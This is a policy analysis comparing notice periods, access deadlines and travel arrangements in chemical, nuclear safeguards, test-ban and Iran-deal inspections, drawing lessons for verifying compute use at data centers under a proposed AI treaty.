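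The exit rule in the draft AI treaty is much stricter than the chemical one. During the 24 hours before inspectors get access, officials from a party to the treaty may inspect "any people or vehicles" leaving the site. This drops the chemical rule's exemptions for pedestrians and personal cars, along with its 12-hour grace period. It would be a real improvement for catching chips and drives, provided that foreign officials could get to the gates quickly. If they couldn't, the host might offer its own officials, who are also "from a Party", and the first records would again come from the suspected country. Even if foreign officials searched everyone from the first minute, data could still leave over the fiber link.

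## IAEA access at 24 hours, at two hours and without notice

Nuclear inspectors can demand entry on much shorter notice than chemical inspectors. Under the Model Additional Protocol, the 1997 template for agreements that widen the IAEA's inspection rights, the usual notice period is 24 hours, or two hours or less if inspectors are already on the site. The agency has visited uranium enrichment plants on two hours' notice under an approach that dates from 1983. These are the most useful precedents for AI inspections so far, but two hours is enough in an enrichment plant largely because nobody can rebuild the pipework in that time.

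### The notice rules

The Additional Protocol grew out of a failure in Iraq, where the IAEA was inspecting declared facilities while the government pursued part of a secret weapons program in adjacent buildings (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, vol. 1, 2010). The protocol therefore gives the agency complementary access, a right to visit places beyond those it routinely inspects, including every building on a nuclear site.

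Article 4 generally requires at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or to check its design, the agency can ask to see any other place on that site at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. The agency must give notice in writing, stating its reasons and what the inspectors intend to do.

Other parts of Article 4 can lengthen the wait. If the IAEA finds an inconsistency in a state's declarations, it must normally let the state explain before asking for access. It can ask for access first if the delay would defeat the purpose of going, but it can't draw conclusions until the state has had a chance to explain. Access takes place only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, so inspectors who give notice at 16:00 on a Friday might not get in until 09:00 on Monday, 65 hours later.

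The 24-hour notice period ends when inspectors arrive at the location itself, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) in the second volume of the same *Review*. There is no extra time for transport from the airport and no perimeter to negotiate. On paper, inspectors could therefore enter after 24 hours, a fifth of the 120 hours that a host can take at an undeclared chemical site.

But the 24 hours are only the minimum notice the agency must give, and the protocol doesn't limit how long the host can then take to grant entry. The chemical treaty allows the host at most 108 hours from landing to entry. Under the protocol, a state that can't open a place the agency has chosen for sampling must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency "without delay" nearby or by other means. There is no deadline for settling a dispute over whether it has done so.

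Inspectors also have fewer rights at an undeclared location than at a declared site. At first they may only take environmental samples, such as soil, water or surface wipes. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't settle the question. This is reasonable for uranium, which leaves particles behind. If the same rule applied to an unregistered data center, wipes from the server racks would not show what the computers were doing, but inspectors would still have to wait for the laboratory results before they could look at the computers.

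The protocol's reach is also uneven. By October 2024, 143 protocols were in force, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024). The United States and China, which agreed in May 2026 to talk about AI safety, both limit access under theirs. The American protocol excludes activities of direct national security significance, so the United States has accepted visits at 24 hours' notice only outside its national security sites. The Chinese protocol gives inspectors no physical access to any facility.

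### What the negotiators argued about

The IAEA's staff first proposed a stricter rule, with no notice for places on a site where inspectors were already working and 24 hours' notice everywhere else. Several governments in Committee 24, which negotiated the protocol in 1996 and 1997, wanted more notice. Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany asked for 24 hours in all cases. Algeria then proposed 36 hours, and Egypt and Syria proposed at least 48. Argentina warned that getting into private property might take more than a day. As late as 1997, Syria and Saudi Arabia argued for 48 or 72 hours because countries had different procedures for admitting inspectors and their equipment.

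These demands were hard to defend because the standard safeguards agreement of 1972 already allowed some inspections without notice, as the table shows.

| Type of visit | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| Most routine inspections (1972) | One week |
| Routine inspections of plutonium, or of uranium enriched above 5 percent (1972) | 24 hours |
| A portion of routine inspections (1972) | None |
| Complementary access in general (1997) | 24 hours |
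| Complementary access on a site that inspectors are already visiting (1997) | Two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances |

Rosenthal and colleagues point out that Algeria, Egypt and Syria were in effect rejecting the no-notice inspections in their own agreements. The committee's chairman eventually refused to reopen the question of 24 hours' notice, citing the 1972 rules.

The staff defended short notice with practical examples. If an inspector touring a plant asked what was behind a door in the control room, making the inspector wait until the next day would be unreasonable. Access to an adjacent building that wasn't used every day might require some notice. In field trials, inspectors who asked for access to another place on a site got it within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The hosts in these trials were presumably cooperative, so the result doesn't show how quickly a host with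 something to hide would give access.

Germany proposed a compromise of two hours "or even less". Australia wanted two hours as a floor because anything shorter might cause problems for some states, and the Netherlands worried that even two hours might be too short to find officials to accompany the inspectors. The final text keeps two hours as the normal minimum and allows less in "exceptional circumstances". Japan understood this to mean a "hot pursuit" or a clear and present danger like the one that had existed in Iraq. The agency's staff thought "hot pursuit" sounded too dramatic, and they also wanted the exception to cover cases where an inspector saw something puzzling and asked for an explanation. The protocol doesn't define "exceptional circumstances", and the agency alone decides when they apply.

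The chemical treaty seems to have had little influence on these notice periods. Rosenthal and colleagues include it in their history of the early safeguards work of 1991 to 1993, but in the later debate on notice, delegations appealed to the IAEA's own rules and practice. The clearest feature the two systems share is managed access, but IAEA staff traced that idea to existing nuclear agreements, which let a state request special arrangements around a commercially sensitive process. The United States cited its experience with arms control agreements and with inspections in the former Soviet Union. The committee adopted neither the chemical treaty's perimeter negotiations nor its exit monitoring.

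### Inspectors who are already inside

Two hours is feasible because the inspectors already have their visas, have traveled to the site and are through the gate, steps that usually take up most of the access time. The host only has to find an escort and a key and protect any secrets in the building the inspectors want to enter. Finding the escort and the key can be difficult, because the officials accompanying the inspectors may not have access to a building that contains no nuclear material.

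Secrets are harder to protect at two hours' notice. A state can ask for managed access to protect commercial information, to meet safety or security requirements, or to prevent the spread of information that would help others build nuclear weapons. The committee rejected "classified information" as a ground after the Netherlands objected that a state could classify anything it wanted. The state decides what is commercially sensitive, but the agency decides which activities it needs to give credible assurance that nothing undeclared is there.

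States can tell the agency in advance which places may need managed access, and the staff reported that this worked easily in the field trials. But Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the negotiating record on how the two sides should agree on terms within the short notice periods. Two hours is therefore enough only if they prepare beforehand. A data center operator could decide in advance which screens to cover and which customers' machines to avoid, and an honest host would then have much less reason to ask for a long notice period.

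The agency may also be able to use the two-hour rule during an unannounced inspection. The text doesn't address this combination, but Rosenthal and colleagues think one could assume that the rule applies. The operator would then have no warning before the inspectors arrived, and the inspectors could request access to any building on the site with two hours' notice. At a registered data center, this would help them find an undeclared hall full of chips, but not a forbidden training run.

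### How American law passes the notice on

The IAEA gives notice to a government, but the site may belong to a company. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* requires the U.S. government to send written notice to the site's owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge "as soon as possible" after it learns that the IAEA wants access. The notice must state the purpose of the visit, why the IAEA chose the location, the planned activities, the expected start and length of the visit, and the inspectors' names and titles. If officials can't deliver the notice, they may post it prominently at the site.

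A company would therefore get most of the 24 hours' notice. The nuclear law gives officials much less opportunity than the chemical rules do to watch the gates before the company knows about the inspection. If Congress copied the nuclear law for AI, the government would tell a company about an inspection almost at once, even if the company was running a forbidden job without the government's knowledge.

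The law also bars inspectors from several kinds of information, including financial, personnel and research data, unless the protocol requires access. Inspectors can learn a great deal about a nuclear site from pipes, containers and radiation readings without seeing a company's research. But the records of an AI training run could well count as research data, and they may be the best evidence of a violation, so a treaty would have to require access to them explicitly.

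### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

The IAEA's experience with centrifuge plants is closer to the data center problem. These plants enrich uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. They use thousands of spinning centrifuges, connected by pipes into groups called cascades. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects them. An inspector who sees only the centrifuges therefore can't tell which one the plant is making, just as an inspector who sees only a hall of AI chips can't tell what they are being used for.

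The owners did not want inspectors to see the centrifuges, because the designs are valuable and would help other countries build weapons. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an interview series from the US national laboratory PNNL, an IAEA official recalls the dispute over the Almelo plant in the Netherlands. Inspectors asked to enter and the operator refused. From outside, the inspectors could not give any assurance that the operator wasn't diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

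The dispute led to the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which brought together six holders of centrifuge technology and the inspectorates of the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear community. The project began in November 1980 and took two and a half years (Menzel 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). The participants settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors make a limited number of visits to the cascade halls each year, at times the operator can't predict.

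*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the usual number of visits as 4 to 14. Without needing to see inside the centrifuges, inspectors look for rearranged pipes and for unreported equipment that feeds uranium into the cascades or takes it out. They compare what they see with photographs of the approved layout, which are kept at the plant in an enclosure sealed by both the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the national authorities. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium and measure the enrichment of the gas through the pipes. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards* reports that the project recommended a "go/no-go" measurement for this purpose.

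For an "unannounced" inspection, the IAEA typically asks for access within two hours of notifying the national authorities. In some countries, inspectors can't make these visits at night, on weekends or on holidays.

National rules can also differ on when the two hours start. In an unofficial copy of Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021 (SaO)* (2021), the English text counts them from the inspectors' arrival and the German text from the announcement. The German text presumably prevails, because German, unlike English, is an official language in Switzerland. If inspectors call ahead from an hour away, counting from arrival gives the operator an extra hour of warning.

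### Where the two hours came from

Nothing in the documents on the project suggests that it measured how quickly an operator could hide a violation and then chose a shorter notice period. Such a measurement would have been convenient for designers of AI inspections.

The best evidence on the project's reasoning is an American contribution, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues' *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (April 1981), about a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. It narrows 290 combinations of instruments, locations and working methods to ten candidate strategies, ranging from radiation monitors on the roof to frequent visits throughout the building. The paper weighs what each strategy could detect against how much centrifuge technology it might reveal. It lists "access delay" among the factors that determine how often inspectors must visit, but it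 neither sets a notice period nor compares one with the time needed to rearrange the pipes.

Under one option in the paper, plant staff would carry sealed instruments around the hall while the inspector waited outside. Gordon and colleagues write that this would need no significant advance notice, because the inspector would not enter a sensitive area. Their reasoning implies that notice mainly served to protect secrets. They doubt that the option is practicable, since the agency would have to verify remotely where each instrument was and whether staff were using it correctly.

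The two-hour figure was most likely an administrative compromise that happened to be short enough, and later accounts also support this reading. Menzel describes the project's problem as making safeguards effective while protecting sensitive information and limiting the burden on operators. Durst and colleagues describe the visits but give no reason for the two hours. In 1997, the American delegation in Committee 24 called two hours' notice for unannounced inspections a practice that had "evolved" in the agency.

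Two hours' notice was short enough because an operator who had spent days reconnecting the cascades couldn't restore the original layout in that time. Some countries ban weekend visits, but this does limited harm because an operator would struggle to convert the plant, produce a useful amount of bomb material and put everything back by Monday. An AI operator, however, could run a forbidden job every weekend and leave no visible change in the data hall.

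### A plant that could make bomb material in days

Visits every few weeks look less adequate at a large modern plant. *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) calculates how much weapons-grade uranium such a plant could produce if its operator converted the plant as quickly as possible. The reference plant has eight units, each with ten cascades of 1,000 centrifuges, and can fuel about 30 large reactors. Its annual capacity is 4,000 tonnes of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort.

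In this scenario, the operator leaves the cascades intact and changes the pipes between them. Nine cascades in a unit enrich uranium from 5 percent to about 34 percent, and the tenth takes it to 94 percent. This is simple, but it wastes a lot of uranium because the cascades have the wrong shape for high enrichment and the operator discards the partly enriched leftovers.

The table gives the results in significant quantities, the IAEA's unit for roughly enough material for one bomb (here 26.9 kilograms of 94 percent enriched uranium).

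| What the operator converts | Stock of 5 percent uranium at the start | Significant quantities produced |
|---|---|---|
| A small plant with a single unit | One month's production | 1.7 in three days |
| All eight units of the reference plant | One month's production | 13 in three days |
| One unit, while seven keep making 5 percent uranium | None | 12 a month |
| One unit, while seven keep making 5 percent uranium | Ten days' production | 17 a month |

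These times exclude changing the pipes and bringing the cascades to a steady state, which according to the paper might also take only days. The paper uses round numbers and describes its scenarios as no more than a guide. Still, the results are in tension with the IAEA's goal, which Durst and colleagues cite, of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Even 14 evenly spaced visits a year would be 26 days apart, and a two-hour notice period is of little use if nobody has a reason to invoke it until three weeks after the violation.

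Goldston and colleagues therefore propose that readings from unattended sensors should prompt the visits. Monitors on the main pipes would measure enrichment, and other instruments would weigh the cylinders of uranium going in and out. Converting a unit would be detectable because it would stop the normal flow through the unit's main pipes. The agency had begun to install the enrichment monitors by 2016, but several of the other devices were still under development.

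An operator could defeat these sensors by telling the agency that a unit was off for maintenance. The authors suggest a second set that would detect the conversion itself:

- seals on the ports that an operator could use to reconnect cascades;
- lasers that detect hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when uranium escapes from an opened pipe;
- cameras with software that reports a change in the pipes without sending out the pictures.

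To protect the plant's secrets, each instrument would transmit only two bits, perhaps every six hours. One would show whether the instrument was working, and the other whether it had seen normal operation or something a person should check. If several independent signals looked wrong, the agency could call an unannounced visit, with inspectors stationed close enough to arrive promptly. The signal could take up to six hours and the notice two, so inspectors could be inside about eight hours after the first sign of trouble, plus the time needed for the agency to decide and the inspectors to travel. If the plant refused, the Director General could call a meeting of the IAEA's governing board within hours.

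The paper acknowledges that false alarms could ruin the scheme. The reference plant would have 24 enrichment monitors, each reporting every six hours, for a total of about 35,000 reports a year. If one report in a thousand were a false alarm, false alarms alone would trigger about 35 visits a year, several times as many as some plants now receive. Requiring several signals to agree would help, as long as they didn't all fail for the same reason. Reliable sensors could also benefit operators by letting them ship cylinders without waiting for an inspector.

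A sensor in a centrifuge plant only has to alert inspectors in time for them to find the altered pipes still in place. A sensor at a data center would also have to record evidence of the computing run, which could stop before inspectors arrived.

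## The longer timetables of the test-ban treaty and the Iran nuclear deal

Two other agreements allow much more time than the IAEA's 24 hours. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, up to nine days can pass between an accusation and the start of an inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed 24 days to settle a dispute over access. These waits are tolerable mainly because an underground explosion or a uranium plant leaves traces that last for weeks or longer.

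### From accusation to inspection under the test-ban treaty

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in 1996. It will not enter into force until every state on an annexed list has ratified it. The inspection rules are in Article IV and in Part II of a protocol, both included in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), published by the CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty's entry into force. An inspection's only purpose is to establish whether someone has carried out a nuclear explosion and, if possible, who did it.

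Any party to the test-ban treaty can request an inspection, but it must support the request with data from the treaty's worldwide network of monitoring stations, its own technical sources, or both. The table shows the deadline for each step.

| Latest time after the request | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | The accused state receives the request |
| About 78 hours | The accused state gives its explanation |
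| 96 hours | The Executive Council decides |
| 5 days | The accused state receives formal notice |
| 6 days | The team arrives at the point of entry |
| 7.5 days | The team reaches the inspection area |
| 9 days | The inspection begins |

The formal notice period is only 24 hours, but the accused state learns where inspectors want to go long before that, because the request it receives on the first day contains the estimated location of the explosion and the proposed boundaries of the inspection area. It may also take part in the Council's debate, though without a vote. If every step takes as long as the treaty allows, the accused state has 210 hours' warning before inspectors start work, or almost nine days, compared with five days for a host at an undeclared chemical site.

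The Council's decision and the team's travel account for most of the extra time. The inspection must begin within 72 hours of the team's landing, compared with 108 hours at an undeclared chemical site. The host must do everything in its power to get the team to the inspection area within 36 hours of landing, unless the two sides agree on another time within the 72 hours.

The voting rule also favors the accused more than the chemical treaty's does. At least 30 of the Council's 51 members must vote for an inspection, so an absence in effect counts as a vote against it, the opposite of its effect under the chemical treaty. If an AI treaty used the test-ban rule, an operator could learn of the accusation 90 hours before the vote and use that time to stop a forbidden training run.

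### An area of up to 1,000 square kilometers

A test-ban inspection covers an area of land, because the accuser usually knows only roughly where the explosion happened. The request must give the estimated coordinates and their margin of error. The area may not exceed 1,000 square kilometers or measure more than 50 kilometers in any direction. The maximum area is more than 6,000 times that of the 16-hectare chemical site in the earlier example, and a circle of that size would be about 36 kilometers across.

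The area must also be continuous. According to *On-Site Inspections*, an American commentary on the protocol, this prevents an accuser from using one inspection to visit several separate places, and the 50-kilometer limit rules out shapes such as a strip one kilometer wide and a thousand long. No state has to accept two inspections at once. If an AI treaty copied these rules, inspectors could not look at both halves of a training run split between data centers 100 kilometers apart.

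The Director-General sets the boundaries in the inspection mandate, and the host can't offer an alternative and negotiate the perimeter the way it can under the chemical treaty. The host can, however, declare restricted-access sites of up to four square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total, which is 5 percent of the largest possible inspection area. Inspectors may place equipment up to the edge of such a site and look at the open ground inside. To enter it, they must show credibly that they can't do their work from outside.

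These exclusions do limited harm when the evidence is spread through the ground. But an exclusion of four square kilometers could cover most data center campuses, and power readings taken at the fence would be a poor substitute for access to the computers.

The rule on buildings would be even worse for AI inspections. Inspectors may not enter buildings until the Council has had a chance to stop the inspection. The only exception is that they may pass through a building that covers the entrance to a mine or cavern. The team has up to 25 days after the Council's approval to send a progress report, and the Council then has 72 hours to end the inspection by majority vote. Buildings can therefore stay closed to inspectors until 32 days after the request. Even then, the inspectors must show that they need to go in, and the host may restrict access or, in exceptional cases, refuse it.

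### Why a week's delay does little harm

An underground nuclear explosion leaves a cavity and shattered rock. Small aftershocks can continue for weeks as the rock settles, and radioactive gases seep toward the surface. Inspectors may listen for aftershocks and sample gas as soon as they start work. They need the Council's consent to continue the inspection before they can look for the cavity with active seismic surveys, and a separate majority vote before they can drill. The treaty puts the less intrusive methods first, which also lets inspectors collect the short-lived evidence before they look for the cavity.

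The most useful gases are radioactive forms of xenon and argon. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* lists four forms of xenon that monitoring stations look for, including xenon-133. These gases are more likely than radioactive particles to escape from an underground explosion, and they don't react with other substances on the way. Argon-37 forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the surrounding soil.

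Both gases decay at a known rate. If a gas has a half-life of h days, the fraction left after t days is

fraction left = 2^(−t/h)

Suppose the accuser requests an inspection on the day of the explosion and the team reaches the area 7.5 days later. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5.2 days, so about 37 percent of it would be left, or 2^(−7.5/5.2). Argon-37 has a half-life of about 35 days, so about 86 percent would be left, or 2^(−7.5/35). The table continues the calculation to the end of the inspection, which may last 60 days from the Council's approval, or 130 with an extension.

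| Days since the explosion | Stage | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | The team reaches the area | 37% | 86% |
| 9 | The inspection begins | 30% | 84% |
| 64 | The inspection ends without an extension | 0.02% | 28% |
| 134 | The inspection ends after the longest extension | Almost none | 7% |

The accuser needs time to analyze its data before requesting an inspection. With each week of delay, about 61 percent of the remaining xenon-133 decays, but only 13 percent of the argon-37. Argon-37 is therefore better evidence when an inspection is slow. Aalseth, Day and colleagues (2010), in *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection*, conclude that its half-life is long enough to complete an inspection before decay limits detection. According to *Development of a low-level Ar-37 calibration standard* (2016), the gas should remain detectable for months.

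Inspectors still have to distinguish it from naturally occurring argon-37. The calibration paper puts the natural level in soil gas at 1 to 200 millibecquerels per cubic meter of air (one millibecquerel is an average of one decay every 1,000 seconds). The detector that Aalseth and colleagues built could measure down to about 45 millibecquerels per cubic meter, so it could detect the higher natural levels.

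Inspectors could even arrive too early to detect gas from a well-contained explosion, which may take days to months to appear, according to *Evaluation of subsurface transport processes of delayed gas signatures*. Gases attributed to North Korea's 2013 test appeared almost two months after it. Carrigan, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Delayed signatures of underground nuclear explosions*, found that containment delays the arrival of radioactive xenon at the surface but also lengthens the period in which instruments can detect it.

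A state can't count on good containment to keep the gas underground, either. For *Gas transport across the low-permeability containment zone of an underground nuclear explosion*, Carrigan, Sun and colleagues (2020) ran a tracer experiment at a Nevada tunnel where the United States had carried out a very well-contained test. Gas still reached the surface when atmospheric pressure was low, apparently through fractures too narrow to see.

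In nine days, the accused state could clear cables, trailers and drilling equipment from the surface, but it couldn't remove the gas from the fractured rock or restore the rock to its former state. The monitoring stations would also have recorded the shock before anyone made an accusation, and the accused state couldn't erase data already held abroad.

### The 24-day procedure in the Iran deal

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. It accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council (2015) endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and attached its text. Section Q of Annex I sets out how the IAEA could get access to a place Iran had not declared:

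1. The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned about the place and asks for an explanation. Iran has no deadline for answering.
2. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the IAEA may request access, giving its reasons in writing.
3. Iran may propose another way to settle the matter. The two sides have 14 days from the request for access to reach a satisfactory arrangement.
4. If they fail, the Joint Commission, made up of the deal's participants, has seven days to consult and to advise on the "necessary means" of resolving the concern.
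5. Iran has three more days to carry out those means.

The 24 days run from the request for access and are made up of periods of 14, seven and three days. They do not include the time taken by the IAEA's first questions, which come before that request.

The Joint Commission had eight members, and five votes were enough to decide on access. *JCPOA Annex IV*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), set no quorum and required the Commission to meet within three days of a request about access. Alterman explains in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites* that the voting rule was meant to stop Russia and China from blocking an inspection on their own. The United States, the three European powers and the EU had exactly five votes. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four would have needed the support of China, Russia or Iran.

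Inspectors would not necessarily have gained access by day 24. The deal's text says that the Commission would "advise", and Hibbs and Persbo (2015), in *Verification in Iran*, take this to mean that the other powers would not themselves decide what Iran had to do. NIAC, an Iranian American advocacy group that defended the deal, instead described the Commission's decision as binding. Either way, the advice did not have to involve a visit. The 24 days are therefore best understood as a limit on how long the dispute could last, with access as one possible outcome.

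### Why some analysts counted more than 24 days

Opponents of the deal often argued that the real delay would be longer. The counts differ mostly because they start or end at different events.

| Count | Begins with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 24 days | The request for access | Iran's deadline to carry out the necessary means |
| 24 days plus an open period | The IAEA's first questions | The same deadline |
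| 54 days | The request for access | The end of a further dispute process |
| 84 days | The request for access | The return of UN sanctions |

The strongest objection is to the open period. *Inspections and Monitoring*, part of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the procedure "24-day (plus)" because Iran could take an unspecified time to answer the first questions. Alterman argues that the deal's good-faith clause would have kept Iran from taking ten years to answer, but that Iran could still have delayed for some time by asking where the information came from or saying it had to assemble experts.

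The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors' Access to Suspicious Sites* counts 54 days because it includes a 30-day dispute process, since Iran would have faced no immediate penalty on day 24. Another 30 days in the Security Council would bring the total to 84. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Stall IAEA Inspectors More Than 78 Days* also includes stages of the dispute process. These longer counts measure the time until Iran would be punished for refusing. Alterman points out that a government could have reached that point sooner by skipping the access procedure and starting the dispute process directly.

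The Bipartisan Policy Center also objected that the IAEA had to tell Iran the basis for its concern before it could request access, so intelligence agencies might have withheld information to protect their sources. This objection would apply to AI inspections too. Under the same rule, a data center operator would learn which job the accuser knew about and which records to delete first.

### What the deadline added to the Additional Protocol

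Defenders of the deal compared the 24 days with the existing rules. The Additional Protocol sets no deadline for resolving a refusal, and *Inspections and Monitoring* notes that the IAEA's older right to seek a "special inspection" has none either. A state could therefore argue with the agency indefinitely without missing a deadline. NIAC claimed that no other international instrument gave the IAEA a comparable way to force access.

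Section Q also left the Additional Protocol in place. The IAEA could still have asked for access to an undeclared place at 24 hours' notice, and if Iran had cooperated, it could have let inspectors in the next day. Calling the 24 days a notice period is therefore misleading, although Iran could have treated them as one by objecting to every request.

Critics wanted "anytime, anywhere" inspections, and Hibbs and Persbo report that the US energy secretary had raised hopes of them in April 2015. Three months later the secretary of state said that arms control had no such standard. American officials added that unrestricted inspections would be possible only under military occupation. The IAEA could work almost unhindered in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War because the country had been defeated.

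An AI treaty would probably need both a short notice period and a deadline for resolving disputes. Without the deadline, an operator given two hours' notice could refuse entry and spend the next month arguing. A deadline of a few days would at least limit the operator's time to tamper with chips or alter paper records.

### The deal's status after the 2025 snapback

Iran accepted the access procedure for 15 years, according to the main text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), but the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) describes the deal as effectively no longer in force.

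On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked the "snapback" in Resolution 2231. The old UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. On 19 September only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep them lifted, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

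China, Iran and Russia reject this account. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, explains their argument that the snapback was void because the three European governments had not completed the deal's dispute process before going to the Security Council. In their view, Resolution 2231 and the sanctions therefore expired on 18 October 2025. The Europeans had started the dispute process in 2020, but the later steps never took place. The Europeans had also used the same argument against Iran when it reduced its commitments. The disagreement continues, and Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, reports that Russia and China ended the monitoring mandate on 17 September 2026.

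Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, and the Congressional Research Service says the IAEA now works there only under the country's basic safeguards agreement. The agency can still seek a special inspection of an undeclared place, but whoever is right about the sanctions, Iran no longer faces a 24-day limit or any other fixed deadline.

### Evidence that the accused can't quickly remove

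Both timetables assume that the accused state can't quickly remove the decisive evidence. That assumption is safe for an underground nuclear explosion but was less safe in Iran. Analysts disagreed over whether Iran could clean up a site in 24 days. Hibbs and Persbo concluded that traces of nuclear material would survive, but that weapons work without such material would be harder to detect.

Section T of the same annex prohibited Iran from using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices, and the access procedure applied to any activity inconsistent with the Iran deal. If the IAEA had suspected that Iran was running such simulations at an undeclared computer center, Iran could have stopped the program and deleted the files before finishing its first letter of explanation. *Inspections and Monitoring* predicted that the ban on weapons-related activities would be quite difficult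 to verify.

The slow 24-day procedure was for undeclared places, where the main worry was a hidden plant that Iran couldn't dismantle without leaving traces. The negotiators didn't rely on it at known enrichment plants. Iran agreed to give the IAEA access to the relevant buildings at Natanz as often as daily for 15 years, and to allow electronic seals and continuous measurement of enrichment.

A 24-day delay would be a bigger problem with a hidden AI cluster. In that time an operator could probably truck away the chips, which, unlike uranium, would leave no residue. Inspectors who found an empty hall with enough power for thousands of chips would have good reason to be suspicious, but they couldn't tell what the chips had been computing.

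## Getting inspectors to the site: entry points, visas and flights

Inspectors need visas, permission to land and a way to get their equipment across the border. Arranging all of this after an accusation could take weeks, and the length of the notice period would then hardly matter. The chemical and test-ban treaties therefore require states to settle most of it when they join. With these arrangements, a team from The Hague could reach the gates of a large data center in China or the United States in about 17 hours. Without them, the team would need almost three days even if the host issued visas quickly.

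### What the treaties settle in advance

The chemical treaty's rules are in Part II of its Verification Annex (OPCW edition), and the test-ban treaty's are in Part II of its protocol (CTBTO edition). Articles 11 and 12 of the Additional Protocol cover inspectors and visas. The table uses the Additional Protocol for 13 EU countries (Centre for International Law, *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement Between the Republic of Austria*, 1998). Most other countries should have the same terms, because protocols to comprehensive safeguards agreements must contain every measure in the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)*.

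| Arrangement | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest journey from the nearest point of entry to a site | 12 hours | 24 hours | No rule |
| Time to reject a proposed inspector | 30 days | 30 days | Three months |
| Delay before a later objection takes effect | 30 days | 30 days | None stated |
| Time to issue a visa | 30 days | 48 hours, or on arrival | One month |
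| Minimum validity of the visa | Two years | As long as the inspection requires | One year |
| Deadline for a chartered plane's flight plan | Six hours before departure | Six hours before departure | No rule |
| Deadline for the host to approve the plan | Three hours before departure | Three hours before departure | No rule |

The gaps in the last column matter because the IAEA's 24 hours' notice runs until inspectors reach the location itself. The agency must either fit the whole journey into that time or send its inspectors before it gives notice.

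### Inspector lists and visas

The OPCW sends every party the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of the inspectors it proposes. A party that doesn't object within 30 days of acknowledging the list has accepted everyone on it. A party can reject people without giving a reason. It can also object later to someone it has accepted, but that objection takes 30 days to come into effect. Once a state has received notice of an inspection, it may not ask for anyone's removal from the team, so it can't delay the team by objecting to its members. The test-ban treaty has the same safeguards.

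The nuclear rules protect the team less well. Under the older standard agreement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the IAEA needed the state's consent for each inspector. The Additional Protocol improves on this by treating no reply within three months as consent, but its Article 11 doesn't stop a state from seeking an inspector's removal after it receives notice.

A state could also reject so many inspectors that too few remained. The chemical and test-ban treaties require each party to accept enough people for inspections to work, and the Director-General can refer a party that doesn't to the Executive Council. Neither treaty sets a deadline for resolving such disputes, so an AI inspectorate would want to settle them long before any accusation.

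Both treaties also exclude nationals of the accuser and the accused from the team. If the United States or China accused the other of a forbidden training run, this rule would exclude all American and Chinese experts, who are probably a large share of the people who know how to examine a big cluster. For nuclear inspections, American law (OpenJurist's *22 USC 8162*) also bars nationals of countries that the United States has designated as supporters of terrorism.

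The chemical treaty's visa rule suits surprise inspections best. Each party must give multiple-entry visas to the inspectors it has accepted within 30 days of acknowledging the list of inspectors, so those inspectors should have valid visas before anyone makes an accusation. Under the Additional Protocol, a new inspector may wait three months for acceptance and another month for a visa, but can then enter repeatedly for at least a year.

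The test-ban treaty lets inspectors apply for visas when they need to travel, and the host must issue them within 48 hours or as soon as the team lands. Forty-eight hours is quick for a visa, but it is twice the treaty's formal notice period, and a sudden batch of applications would reveal that a team was coming. That warning does little harm under the test-ban treaty, because the accused state already has the inspection request. At a data center, it would give a guilty operator two extra days.

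### Points of entry and aircraft

A party to the chemical treaty must name its points of entry within 30 days of joining. Inspectors must be able to reach any site in the country from at least one of them within 12 hours. The accuser chooses which point of entry the team will use. Changes to the list take effect only after 30 days, so a state can't redirect a team to a distant airport after an accusation.

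The test-ban treaty allows 24 hours of travel instead of 12, presumably because nuclear tests usually take place in remote areas. Large data centers need power lines and fiber connections, and many are close to cities. An AI treaty could therefore set a shorter limit for registered sites, perhaps two hours.

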